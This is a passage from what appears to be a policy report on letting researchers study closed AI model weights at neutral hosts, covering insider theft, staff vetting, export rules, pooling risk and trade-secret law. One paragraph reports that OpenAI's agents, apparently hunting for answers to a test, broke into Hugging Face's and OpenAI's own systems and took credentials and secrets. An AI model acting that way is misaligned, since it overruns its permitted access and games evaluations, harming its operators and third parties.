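In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release on the remaining counts. Business Today's *Ex Google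 engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported on 21 October, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, that the US government has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

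A host should not rely on the threat of prison to deter insiders. In the case of a former Google engineer who copied company files for a year, prosecutors asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while the sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most. The judge had earlier called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief at a university might be much more successful.

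Lawyers for Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, argued that many employees and contractors could open the same documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but a host should still limit how many people can open the developer's files, because mass copying is easier to notice when fewer people have access.

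### Five levels of trust

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. Obligations increase with the level.

| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
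| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and her referees, notice of travel, agreement to the rules on dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

Employers would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the protected rooms without an escort. Visiting researchers and SenL-4 employees would need a SenL-5 escort throughout their stay.

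The draft requires two vetted people to be present at all times. This presumably applies only when someone is inside, since the draft also sets alarm rules for unoccupied rooms. Keeping two people there day and night would take 17,520 hours of work a year, or ten to eleven full-time staff. A university could reduce the staffing needed by locking the room overnight.

Dual authorisation applies the same idea to commands. Two people would have to approve a sensitive operation on the weights, such as copying them to another machine, and at least one would have to be a SenL-5 custodian. The host could split a cryptographic key between them so that neither half worked alone. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the ten administrators is willing to steal is 9.6%, but the chance that at least two are is 0.4%.

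That calculation assumes the administrators act independently. A spy who has recruited one administrator may also recruit another who is her friend, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The system must also verify who is physically present. The draft requires a second form of identification at the door because Ding's intern would have fooled a host that checked only badges.

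The vetting is less convincing. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. The law limits which sources a private employer can use. Rules about foreign contacts and second jobs also depend heavily on honest answers, and prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about his ties to either Chinese company.

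A university cannot simply ask the government to clear its staff. According to a RAND report on vetting, an agency has to sponsor each applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. Looking after a company's unclassified model would not qualify. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or a new law. Sharing information would suit a neutral host best, because an agency could warn it about an applicant without taking over the deposit. But the host would then be letting the government influence its hiring.

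Some US states also restrict how employers monitor their staff. The draft singles out California and Illinois. NDIF's computers are in Illinois, though some of that state's rules exempt public bodies.

### Export controls on closed weights

More than half of new US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas, so a host that admitted only US citizens would exclude many of the people best able to use it. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard.

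US export law can make it harder to give foreign staff and visiting researchers access to the weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A university may therefore need a licence to show a foreign student controlled technology in its own laboratory. The rule applies to deposited weights only if the government controls their export.

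In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to much of the world. It exempted published weights. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

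As of October 2026, no general control on closed weights appears to have replaced the rule. Restrictions on dealing with sanctioned parties and on certain military uses still apply. The government can also act against individual models, as it did in June 2026 with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is awkward for a host, which could at least use a published rule to check which researchers needed a licence before they relocated for a project.

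Nationality is also a poor test of honesty. The rule on deemed exports does not cover permanent US residents, and Ding became one in 2021, the year before his first upload. The same rule would have stopped many honest foreign students from seeing his files without a licence.

### Restricted research on campus

Universities usually avoid needing export licences by relying on the fundamental research exclusion. This exclusion exempts technology that results from research from export rules if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publication. A typical interpretability paper would qualify.

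The exclusion covers the results of research, not controlled technology supplied for it. If the government put closed weights back on the control list, a university could not claim they were exempt because its professors planned to publish papers about them.

The developer's contract could also cause the university to lose its exclusion. The rules allow a sponsor to review a paper briefly and remove confidential information that it supplied, but not to hold a general veto over publication. A deposit agreement could therefore give the developer 30 days to check a paper for trade secrets, but not the right to suppress an embarrassing result.

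Many universities have stricter policies of their own. Stanford generally refuses research that requires secrecy or excludes people by citizenship. MIT keeps its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, away from its main campus. Northeastern, which leads NDIF, has a separate institute for security-sensitive research in Burlington, Massachusetts.

An affiliated site of this kind is the most practical way around a campus ban. It could hire vetted administrators and house the machine, while researchers on campus submitted experiments remotely. But this works only if the rules let foreign researchers use the results.

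### What secure data centres for statistics can teach

Governments already let academics study data they cannot take away. The US Census Bureau runs research data centres with universities, where economists use confidential records on people and businesses. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a similar programme, the Secure Research Service.

| | US research data centres | ONS Secure Research Service |
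|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | People who pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Foreigners must have lived in the US for three of the past five years | People with suitable qualifications or experience who complete training and sign a declaration |
| Projects | Agencies approve each one | A panel approves each one |
| Data | Stay on government servers | Stay on government servers |
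| Results | Staff check them before release | Staff check them before release |
| Maximum prison sentence for unlawful disclosure | Five years | Two years |

The US programme dates from the 1990s and the British one from the 2000s. Neither appears to have reported an approved researcher stealing records to sell or publish. People in the field usually describe procedural breaches, such as sharing a login or noting down figures that staff have not cleared.

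This record is good evidence that ordinary academics without security clearances, including foreigners, will follow strict rules. A host could copy the training, the project approvals and the bans for people who break the rules. It could also suspend a whole department for one member's breach, which would give colleagues a reason to watch each other.

The statistical centres' record is much weaker evidence of security against professional spies. The centres may have avoided theft partly because few capable thieves wanted their data. A foreign government has little use for a small business's tax return, but might spend millions to obtain a frontier model.

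Statistical results are easier to check than model activations. Staff can refuse a table if one of its cells describes only a few people. No comparable rule exists for activations, because nobody can say how many values from a given layer are too many to release. Manual checks would also slow down researchers who run hundreds of experiments a day.

Statistical confidentiality statutes make the unlawful disclosure of protected records a crime in itself, but a third party hosting commercial weights would have to rely on contracts, computer crime law and trade secrets law. US trade secrets law allows up to ten years in prison for each count, but prosecutors have to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than its owner.

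### What people could carry away in their heads

Staff who check results can inspect files but not what a researcher remembers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These may be in code or documents, or only in people's minds, and some are simple enough for an employee to explain in a few sentences at a party.

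The report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, who consistently rated human intelligence, meaning the gathering of secrets through people, as the biggest threat. This includes bribing employees, planting job candidates, and listening to employees who say too much at a conference. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. A postdoctoral researcher who spent two years studying Claude's internals could take that knowledge to a competitor without ever exceeding a download limit.

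An insider's knowledge of training methods might be more valuable to a competitor than the weights. A stolen model is useful immediately, but it is only one model. A better training method could improve every model the competitor builds afterwards, if it has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

Keeping the weights in place does not fully protect the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of these innovations. The host's engineers would also see the code that runs the model and the shape of every layer. Anyone who helped adapt that code to NNsight would understand it especially well.

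Host staff would know much less than the developer's own staff, because the host would not normally have the training code or the results of failed experiments. Depositing the training records that researchers need to compare models would narrow that gap, so a well-documented deposit is better for science but gives insiders more to steal.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for this knowledge, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The second requires training, procedures for departing staff and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, all of which a university could do. The third adds formal compartments and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. The fourth adds reviews of publications, strict policies on foreign travel and screening as people leave the building. Few academics would accept those conditions, and the experts disagreed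 about whether such costly measures were worthwhile.

An organisation can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. A university might aim for SL3 for the weights but only SL2 for know-how. The developer would then have to choose what to tell the host knowing that a competitor might eventually learn it. It could share most of the training record for a retired model whose methods are already common in the industry. For a current model, it might share little more than researchers need to run their experiments.

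## Whether pooling several developers' weights raises the danger

Much of the cost of guarding deposited weights stays the same however many models a facility holds. Keeping two vetted people on duty day and night takes ten or eleven full-time staff, whether they guard weights from one developer or five. Five separate hosts would need more than fifty. A single facility could spend the savings on better hardware or stronger test attacks. Researchers there could also run the same experiment on Claude, GPT and Gemini.

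If several developers' weights are stored together, one break-in could expose them all. Pooling also attracts stronger attackers. Even the most capable states give top priority to only a few operations, and they are far more likely to direct one at a building that holds five leading developers' models than at a university machine that holds one retired model.

### The arithmetic for five developers

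Suppose five developers each deposit one model, and any host has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen over some period. The 5% is invented for illustration. With five separate hosts and independent thefts, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵), and the chance that all five are stolen is about 3 in 10 million (0.05⁵). If one host holds all five at the same 5% risk, and a thief who gets in takes everything, both chances are 5%.

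Thieves would take 0.25 models on average under either arrangement. Pooling makes thefts rarer but larger, so the better choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of models stolen. In this table, the theft of one model does one unit of harm.

| How the harm adds up | Expected harm, five hosts | Expected harm, one host | One host is better if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first theft matters | 0.226 | 0.05 | 22.6% |
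| Every theft does equal harm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Harm grows with the square of the number lost | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.2% |

If a hostile state or criminal group steals models to use for hacking, the first theft probably does most of the damage, because the leading models have similar abilities. Commercial losses are closer to the second row, since each developer loses its own product. The third row could apply if a thief combined design ideas from all five models, which is possible but more speculative.

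A single developer's own model faces a 5% risk at the host under either arrangement. Pooling helps that developer if the shared budget makes the building safer, and hurts it if the other four models attract attackers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The developer with the least valuable model therefore has the most reason to refuse to pool.

The figure of 3 in 10 million also holds only if the hosts fail independently, and five hosts would probably use many of the same chips and programs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single flaw opens all five, while each host's total risk stays at 5%. The chance of losing at least one model falls slightly, to 19.4%, but the chance of losing all five rises to 1%, about 32,000 times higher. Separate hosts protect well against a total loss only if they use different chips and programs. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues recommends a diverse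 set of suppliers where feasible, and requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between sites.

Developers would also keep their own copies, and the deposits would add to the risk those copies already carry. The next table uses an assumed risk of 5% for each developer's own copy also.

| Arrangement | At least one model lost | All five lost |
|---|---|---|
| No deposits | 22.6% | 3 in 10 million |
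| Deposits at five separate hosts | 40.1% | 9 in a million |
| Deposits at one shared host | 26.5% | 5% |

Pooling can't reduce the chance of at least one theft to 5%, because a thief could still steal from the developers. A shared host adds 3.9 percentage points to that chance, while separate hosts add 17.5. Separate hosts are still the better choice for somebody who mainly fears losing all five models at once.

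### Clouds that already hold several developers' models

Commercial clouds have pooled closed models for some time. Amazon made OpenAI's flagship model generally available on its Bedrock service on 8 September 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Bedrock already offered Anthropic's Claude, and InfoQ (2026) notes that both companies' models run on the same managed infrastructure. Microsoft also offers Claude and GPT models on one platform, and Google Cloud runs models from Anthropic and Mistral alongside its own Gemini.

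| Cloud service | Developers whose models it offers | Who runs the models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Amazon, in a separate account for each developer in each region |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Anthropic operates Claude itself on Microsoft's machines |
| Google Cloud | Google, Anthropic, Mistral and others | Google, as a managed service |

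Amazon's accounts prevent developers from accessing each other's software or customers' prompts. But AWS states that the Bedrock service team owns and operates all of these accounts, so an intruder who took over that team's systems might reach several developers' models. Amazon also advertises "zero operator access" in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, with exceptions for particular models, but that promise concerns customers' data and gives developers little assurance about their weights.

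Under Microsoft's arrangement, Anthropic operates the model and processes the customers' data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A research host could copy this by supplying the machines and letting each developer's staff run its own model. Fewer of the host's employees would then need access to the weights, but the developer could see what researchers were doing, which a neutral host is supposed to prevent. Even Amazon's separation is incomplete, because AWS requires customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer.

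Anthropic lets Google, a direct competitor, serve Claude to customers. This is strong evidence that developers will put valuable models on a rival's machines when the terms are good enough, but weaker evidence that they would accept a shared research host. Cloud providers bring developers revenue and have very large security teams, and their customers see only the models' answers. Researchers at the host would see activations, and the host would have to keep the five developers' model internals separate from one another, as well as their files.

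### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best recent evidence of what can happen to a shared model host. The attack took place on 9–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

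Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. The spread is the worrying part for a pooled deposit, because separation between developers is only useful if it holds after an attacker has taken over one of the machines.

But Hugging Face was a much easier target than a well-designed deposit would be. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), the site has 18 million users and more than three million open-weight models. A research host might have a few hundred users and a strict limit on outgoing data. The agents were also looking for answers to a test, so the attack is weak evidence of how well the site would have resisted someone trying to steal private weights.

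The episode also doesn't show that developers would be safer keeping everything themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems too, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud. The agents had an advantage there because OpenAI was running them on its own machines.

### When somebody buys the host

Hugging Face also shows that a host's neutrality can change with its owner. On 3 September, less than two months after the attack ended, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company. The price is $12.93 billion, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

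Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting every model builder and chips from rival makers. Such a promise depends partly on who is in charge. Huang resigned in November, which raised doubts about the purchase and about Nvidia's commitment to open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026). He returned after eleven days, as dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.

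Developers react to changes of ownership. SpaceX, which Elon Musk leads, bought the company behind Cursor, a coding tool that offered OpenAI's models. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw them in November 2026 because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract, The Indian Express reports.

Withdrawing from Cursor meant cutting off an API, but a developer leaving a host would have to get its weights back or make sure the host had destroyed them. A deposit contract should therefore let developers withdraw before a new owner takes control. It could also name another host in advance so research can continue. Nobody can buy a public university in the same way, but a change of funder or operating contractor could have a similar effect.

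### Separate zones, keys and staff

A shared facility could give each developer its own zone, with separate machines, storage, encryption keys and administrators. An administrator for one zone could not enter another or decrypt the weights stored there.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting into the building and then an independent 20% chance of getting into each of the five zones. The chance of losing at least one model is 3.4%, and the chance of losing all five is 16 in a million, compared with 5% in a building without zones. The zoned building is less likely to lose any model than five separate hosts that each have a 5% chance of a break-in, but about 50 times more likely to lose all five. However, the zones would share doors, power, senior managers and probably software, so the real chance of a total loss would be considerably higher than 16 in a million.

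If every zone needed its own two people at all hours, the facility would employ as many guards as five separate hosts and lose much of the saving that justified pooling. It could instead share guards at the outer door and assign separate custodians only for the weights. But the US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the staff who approve sensitive operations to make collusion harder, and rotation is difficult if each zone has only two or three custodians.

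Zones would still allow some comparisons between models. For example, a researcher could give two models the same 1,000 prompts, and software in each zone would calculate how similar that model's activations are for every pair of prompts. This produces 499,500 numbers for each model, or about 1 megabyte, which could leave each zone in 100 seconds at 10 kilobytes per second. The researcher could then compare the two sets to see whether the models group the prompts in the same way, even if the models have different widths.

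Other methods, such as training a single sparse autoencoder on two models to find features they share, need the raw activations of both models in one place. For a layer 16,384 numbers wide, the activations for a million tokens take up about 33 gigabytes, and sending them out of a zone at the same rate would take 38 days. The SL5 draft would require the host to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. A third zone could receive both sets of activations, but it would then hold two competitors' data together.

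### Several smaller sites

Developers could also split the models between two or more buildings. The table again uses a 5% risk for each site and assumes that a thief takes everything there. It counts only the deposited copies.

| Layout | At least one model lost | All five lost | Pairs of models at the same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 5% | 10 of 10 |
| Two sites, with three models and two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 4 of 10 |
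| Five sites | 22.6% | 3 in 10 million | 0 of 10 |

Using two sites cuts the chance of a total loss by a factor of 20, but researchers can directly compare fewer than half of the possible pairs of models. They could still run the same experiment at both sites and combine the summaries. The sites would need matching hardware and software, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's activations slightly. But matching equipment makes it more likely that one flaw would expose both sites.

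### Loading one model at a time

A host with five models could run one at a time and keep the other four encrypted, with their keys stored elsewhere. A thief who got in for a day could then copy at most one set of usable weights. This would also save money, because running five trillion-parameter models at once would take ten servers with eight H200 GPUs each, while running one at a time would take two.

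The protection depends on catching intruders quickly. If the host loaded a different model each week, an attacker who stayed hidden for five weeks could take all five. Researchers would also need five weeks to repeat an experiment on every model. They could save summaries from each and compare them later, but they could not study two closed models talking to each other, such as what happens inside one when the other tries to deceive it.

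A sensible first pooled deposit would be two developers' retired models, kept in separate zones. Losing both would do limited harm, and the host could run them together long enough to learn which comparisons are useful.

### What rivals could learn from each other

Even if nobody steals the weights, developers may worry that competitors will learn something through a shared facility. A researcher with ties to one company could study another's model. An engineer who had adapted three developers' code to the host's software would know more about how the three designs differ than almost anyone else in the industry, and could take a job with a fourth developer.

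The host can reduce these risks by limiting what each person can see. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls partly on need-to-know and time-limited access. Each engineer could work on only one developer's code, and researchers could declare their employers and funders for each project. Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that sees both sides' confidential information and stays out of competitive decisions for a while afterwards. A host could impose similar limits on the few employees who needed access to several zones, though some good engineers would refuse the job on those terms.

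Published comparisons are harder to control, because the comparison itself may be what a competitor wants. A paper reporting that one model achieved the same result with half as many layers would be useful to every other developer. The host could allow findings about safety and hold back those about efficiency. However, explaining why one model resists an attack better may involve describing its design. Each developer could check the passages about its own model before publication, without seeing the passages about other developers' models.

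## Whether trade secrets survive a deposit

Developers protect their weights mainly as trade secrets. A patent would require them to publish how an invention works, and it is unclear whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced. If a court decided that weights were no longer secret after a deposit, the developer could lose the right to sue competitors who used them.

### Secrecy, value and reasonable care

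The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means.

A closed model's weights fit this definition well. Customers pay for Claude partly because they cannot run a copy themselves, and Anthropic restricts access to the weights. Llama's weights do not qualify, because Meta lets anyone download them. A retired model's weights could be a borderline case if better open-weight models were free, though potential value also counts under the definition.

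The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has almost the same test. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, and its secrecy must give it commercial value. Whoever controls it must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The owner of a trade secret can show it to someone who has promised to keep it without losing protection. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over a pesticide maker's test data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an owner loses the right by telling people who have no obligation of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

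Careless disclosure, however, could end trade secret protection. If a host gave researchers accounts without asking them to sign anything, and the developer knew but did nothing, a court could decide that the developer had stopped taking reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The measures don't have to be perfect, so a theft would not by itself prove that they were inadequate. The developer may also lose protection for only part of what it deposited. For example, if the host published a file of layer names, which can reveal a model's architecture, those details would no longer be secret, but the weights still would be.

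The US definition also covers people who learn a secret by mistake, if they find out it is a secret before they materially change their position. A host that sends someone the wrong file should therefore tell the recipient immediately.

US law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and EU law allows it for people who lawfully have the product and have not agreed otherwise. Interpretability research is a form of reverse engineering, so a researcher who had not agreed to any restrictions could argue that she was free to sell whatever she learned from a model's activations.

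### Federal agencies and public records

Anyone may ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a competitor could request the deposited weights. The agency would probably refuse under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The leading case on this exemption began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked for data on the food-stamp payments each grocery shop received. Lower courts had long asked whether disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm", but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Three justices would still have required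 genuine harm to the owner's business.

The Supreme Court left open whether the government must promise confidentiality for FOIA Exemption 4 to apply. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) reports that the Department of Justice's guidance does not require such a promise. A developer should still get one in writing, because the department's guide to the exemption cites several rulings that companies could not claim confidentiality after an agency had said it would publish the information.

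To withhold a record, an agency must also foresee harm from releasing it, and courts disagree about what counts as harm. According to the guide, some look for damage to the company's business, while a California court considered the loss of privacy sufficient. Releasing the weights of a model still on sale would meet either standard. Damage to the business would be harder to show for a retired model that open-weight models had overtaken.

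The exemption covers only information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government, so it may not protect results that the agency's own scientists produce. A cooperative research agreement could help, because the Federal Technology Transfer Act lets agencies protect some results of joint research with companies for up to five years. In the 1990s, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration withhold its computer-readable nautical charts under that act, in *DeLorme Publishing Company v. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration*.

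Federal employees who leak business secrets without legal authority also risk prosecution under the *Trade Secrets Act*, a section of the U.S. Code titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. Those convicted face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs. The act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so it probably does not apply to most of the staff at Los Alamos and Argonne, which are run by contractors. Those staff could still be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, which carries a much longer maximum sentence.

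FOIA may not reach contractor-run laboratories either. John Gilmore, a software engineer, asked the Department of Energy for CLERVER, a video-conferencing program developed at Sandia, and sued when it refused. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against him on this point. According to the later settlement agreement in *Gilmore v. DOE*, the court held that the laboratory was not a government agency, that the documents were not agency records and that Exemption 4 protected them anyway. The ruling is encouraging for a developer considering Los Alamos, but other courts do not have to follow it.

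### When the government breaks a promise

If a federal host disclosed the weights, the developer might claim compensation under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Monsanto* established that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had submitted data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency so that it could sell the products, and the agency later gained wider powers to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

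| Date of submission | Promise in the pesticide law | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes, unless arbitration gave Monsanto adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could disclose much of the data | No |

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that the Trade Secrets Act guaranteed confidentiality in the earliest period, so a developer should insist on an explicit promise before delivering the weights. But the promise that helped Monsanto was in a statute. If an agency broke a promise in a contract, a court might tell the developer to sue for breach of contract instead.

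The case would also be less useful to a developer against an agency that secretly ran the model for its own purposes. The Court said the value of a trade secret lay in the owner's advantage over competitors, and the developer might keep that advantage if the model stayed inside the government. The developer also could not use the Constitution's compensation rule to stop an authorised disclosure, because the Court held that an owner in Monsanto's position must seek payment afterwards.

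Accidental disclosure can also lead to legal claims. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the drug company Jerome Stevens seek damages over its allegation that the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets on a website.

### State and private universities

NDIF involves Northeastern, which is a private university, and the University of Illinois, a state body that houses NDIF's computers. A developer that signed a contract only with Northeastern could overlook the rules that apply where the weights would be stored.

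Illinois exempts trade secrets from its public records law if a company supplied them under a claim of confidentiality and disclosure would cause competitive harm. This test is close to the one the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records. The developer would have to mark the weights, code and documentation as confidential when it delivered them. The exemption covers only what the developer claims as confidential, so it might not cover an administrator's email describing the model's design. Other states have different rules.

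If a state university lost the weights, the developer might struggle to recover damages. The US Constitution generally prevents private parties from suing a state for money in federal court without its consent, and courts usually treat a state university as part of the state. The Supreme Court rejected Congress's attempts to lift this immunity for patents in 1999 and for copyright in 2020. Congress does not appear to have clearly tried to lift it for trade secrets.

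A federal judge could still order university officials to prevent an unlawful disclosure, but the developer would have to seek compensation through whatever route the state allows. Illinois sends damages claims against the University of Illinois to a special Court of Claims and limits most awards for negligence and other torts to $2 million.

The developer could also argue that the state had taken its property. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a photographer after the University of Houston used his picture without permission. A leaked trade secret would be a stronger case, because the developer couldn't license the secret once everyone knew it, while a photographer can go on licensing his picture.

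Northeastern is a private university, so it has no state immunity and public records laws generally don't apply to it. But Massachusetts limits many tort claims against charities to $20,000 when the harm arises from their charitable work, which probably includes research. The limit doesn't apply to breach of contract, so a developer should write the university's security duties into the agreement instead of relying on a negligence claim.

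### What a court could do after a leak

US courts can order someone who misuses a trade secret to stop and to pay for the loss, with extra damages if the misuse was wilful and malicious. These remedies work best against a known competitor with money and would do little about an anonymous upload of the weights.

Once a secret is public, a court may not even order people to stop sharing it. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had republished code for decrypting DVDs, because the code had already spread widely. Weights could spread just as fast, as Meta's LLaMA weights did after they leaked. The developer could still sue anyone who broke a promise to it, and training methods that had not leaked would remain protected.

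A host is unlikely to be able to insure against the theft of a leading model. Suppose the theft would cost the developer $5 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. An insurer would need $50 million a year to cover the expected loss, more than five times NSF's entire $9 million grant for NDIF. For a retired model worth $50 million, the same calculation gives $500,000 a year, which a well-funded host might be able to afford. (The model values and the 1% are invented.) Cyber insurance commonly excludes the lost value of trade secrets, so a host would probably need a special policy for either model.

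The host could instead agree to indemnify the developer, or cover its losses. Many state universities cannot legally make such an open-ended promise, and federal agencies generally need permission from Congress. Congress gave that permission for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act, which has the Department of Energy indemnify its contractors. A similar law could cover deposited weights, but taxpayers would then be insuring some of the world's most valuable companies against commercial losses.

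A more realistic agreement would limit the host's liability to its insurance cover, except for deliberate wrongdoing. Software escrow agents also commonly limit their liability. Because the developer could not expect full compensation if the host's security failed, it would have to rely on inspecting that security.

### What researchers may use and remember

Hurel and colleagues list useful contractual controls and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for them. But they designed the list for outside evaluations, so it does not cover what researchers may remember or who pays for a stolen model. The rest of the contract could follow the example of software escrow agreements, which name the events that release the code. A deposit agreement could similarly name the events, such as a failed security test, that require the host to suspend access or return the weights.

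The first clause should specify what researchers may do. A blanket ban on reverse engineering would prohibit the research that the deposit is for. The agreement could allow researchers to read, record and alter activations to study the model, but forbid them to reconstruct its parameters or train a competitor. Hurel and colleagues also suggest non-compete clauses. These would be hard on a student looking for her first job, and they are largely unenforceable against employees in California. Restricting what she may do with confidential information would be fairer.

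This clause should also give the host a formal licence. As the Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto*, a trade secret passes to the trustee if its owner goes bankrupt. The trustee might want to end the deposit, but US bankruptcy law gives licensees of trade secrets some protection against losing their rights.

Information that researchers remember is harder to deal with. Technology companies sometimes agree to a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they retain in unaided memory. A developer would be unwise to accept a broad clause, because the developer would give up its claim to any design ideas that researchers remembered. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for criminal juries, states that information an employee has memorised may be a trade secret, but distinguishes such information from personal skills.

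Without such a clause, a researcher could not be sure what she was allowed to use in her next job. A compromise would let her use general skills, research methods and anything already public, but would protect specific categories, such as the model's architecture and training data, for perhaps three years. The developer should name the categories but not list the secrets, because a thief could use the list as a guide.

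### Publication and ownership

Secrecy conflicts most directly with academic work when a finding depends on the model's design. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model ignores safety instructions given at the start of a long conversation. She traces the fault to its attention layers. To make the model cheaper to run, only every sixth layer can attend to the start of the conversation, while the others attend only to the last thousand or so tokens.

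Her explanation would help other researchers look for the same fault, but it would also show competitors how the developer had cut its costs. Google has published a similar design for its open-weight model Gemma 3, so the general idea is not secret, though the developer's decision to use it and the exact numbers might be.

If the developer has 30 days to check a draft for trade secrets, an independent expert could settle disputes about what to remove. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach for audits, in which companies can correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In this example, the researcher could publish the fault, the prompts that reveal it and its general cause, but leave out how often the long-range layers occur. The host could keep the full version for other approved researchers.

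Even this would be a significant loss for science. Journal reviewers would have to sign confidentiality agreements to check the full result, and most scientists could not repeat it. Universities usually expect doctoral theses to be public, so a student would take a risk if her main finding depended on a protected detail. She should be able to ask the developer for a decision before spending years on the project.

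Ownership should be simpler, except for federally funded inventions. Researchers could own their papers and methods, while the developer owned the weights and any altered version of them. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university can usually keep the rights to inventions it makes with a federal grant, but it generally needs the agency's approval to transfer them to a company. A host with NSF money therefore could not simply promise the developer every patent.

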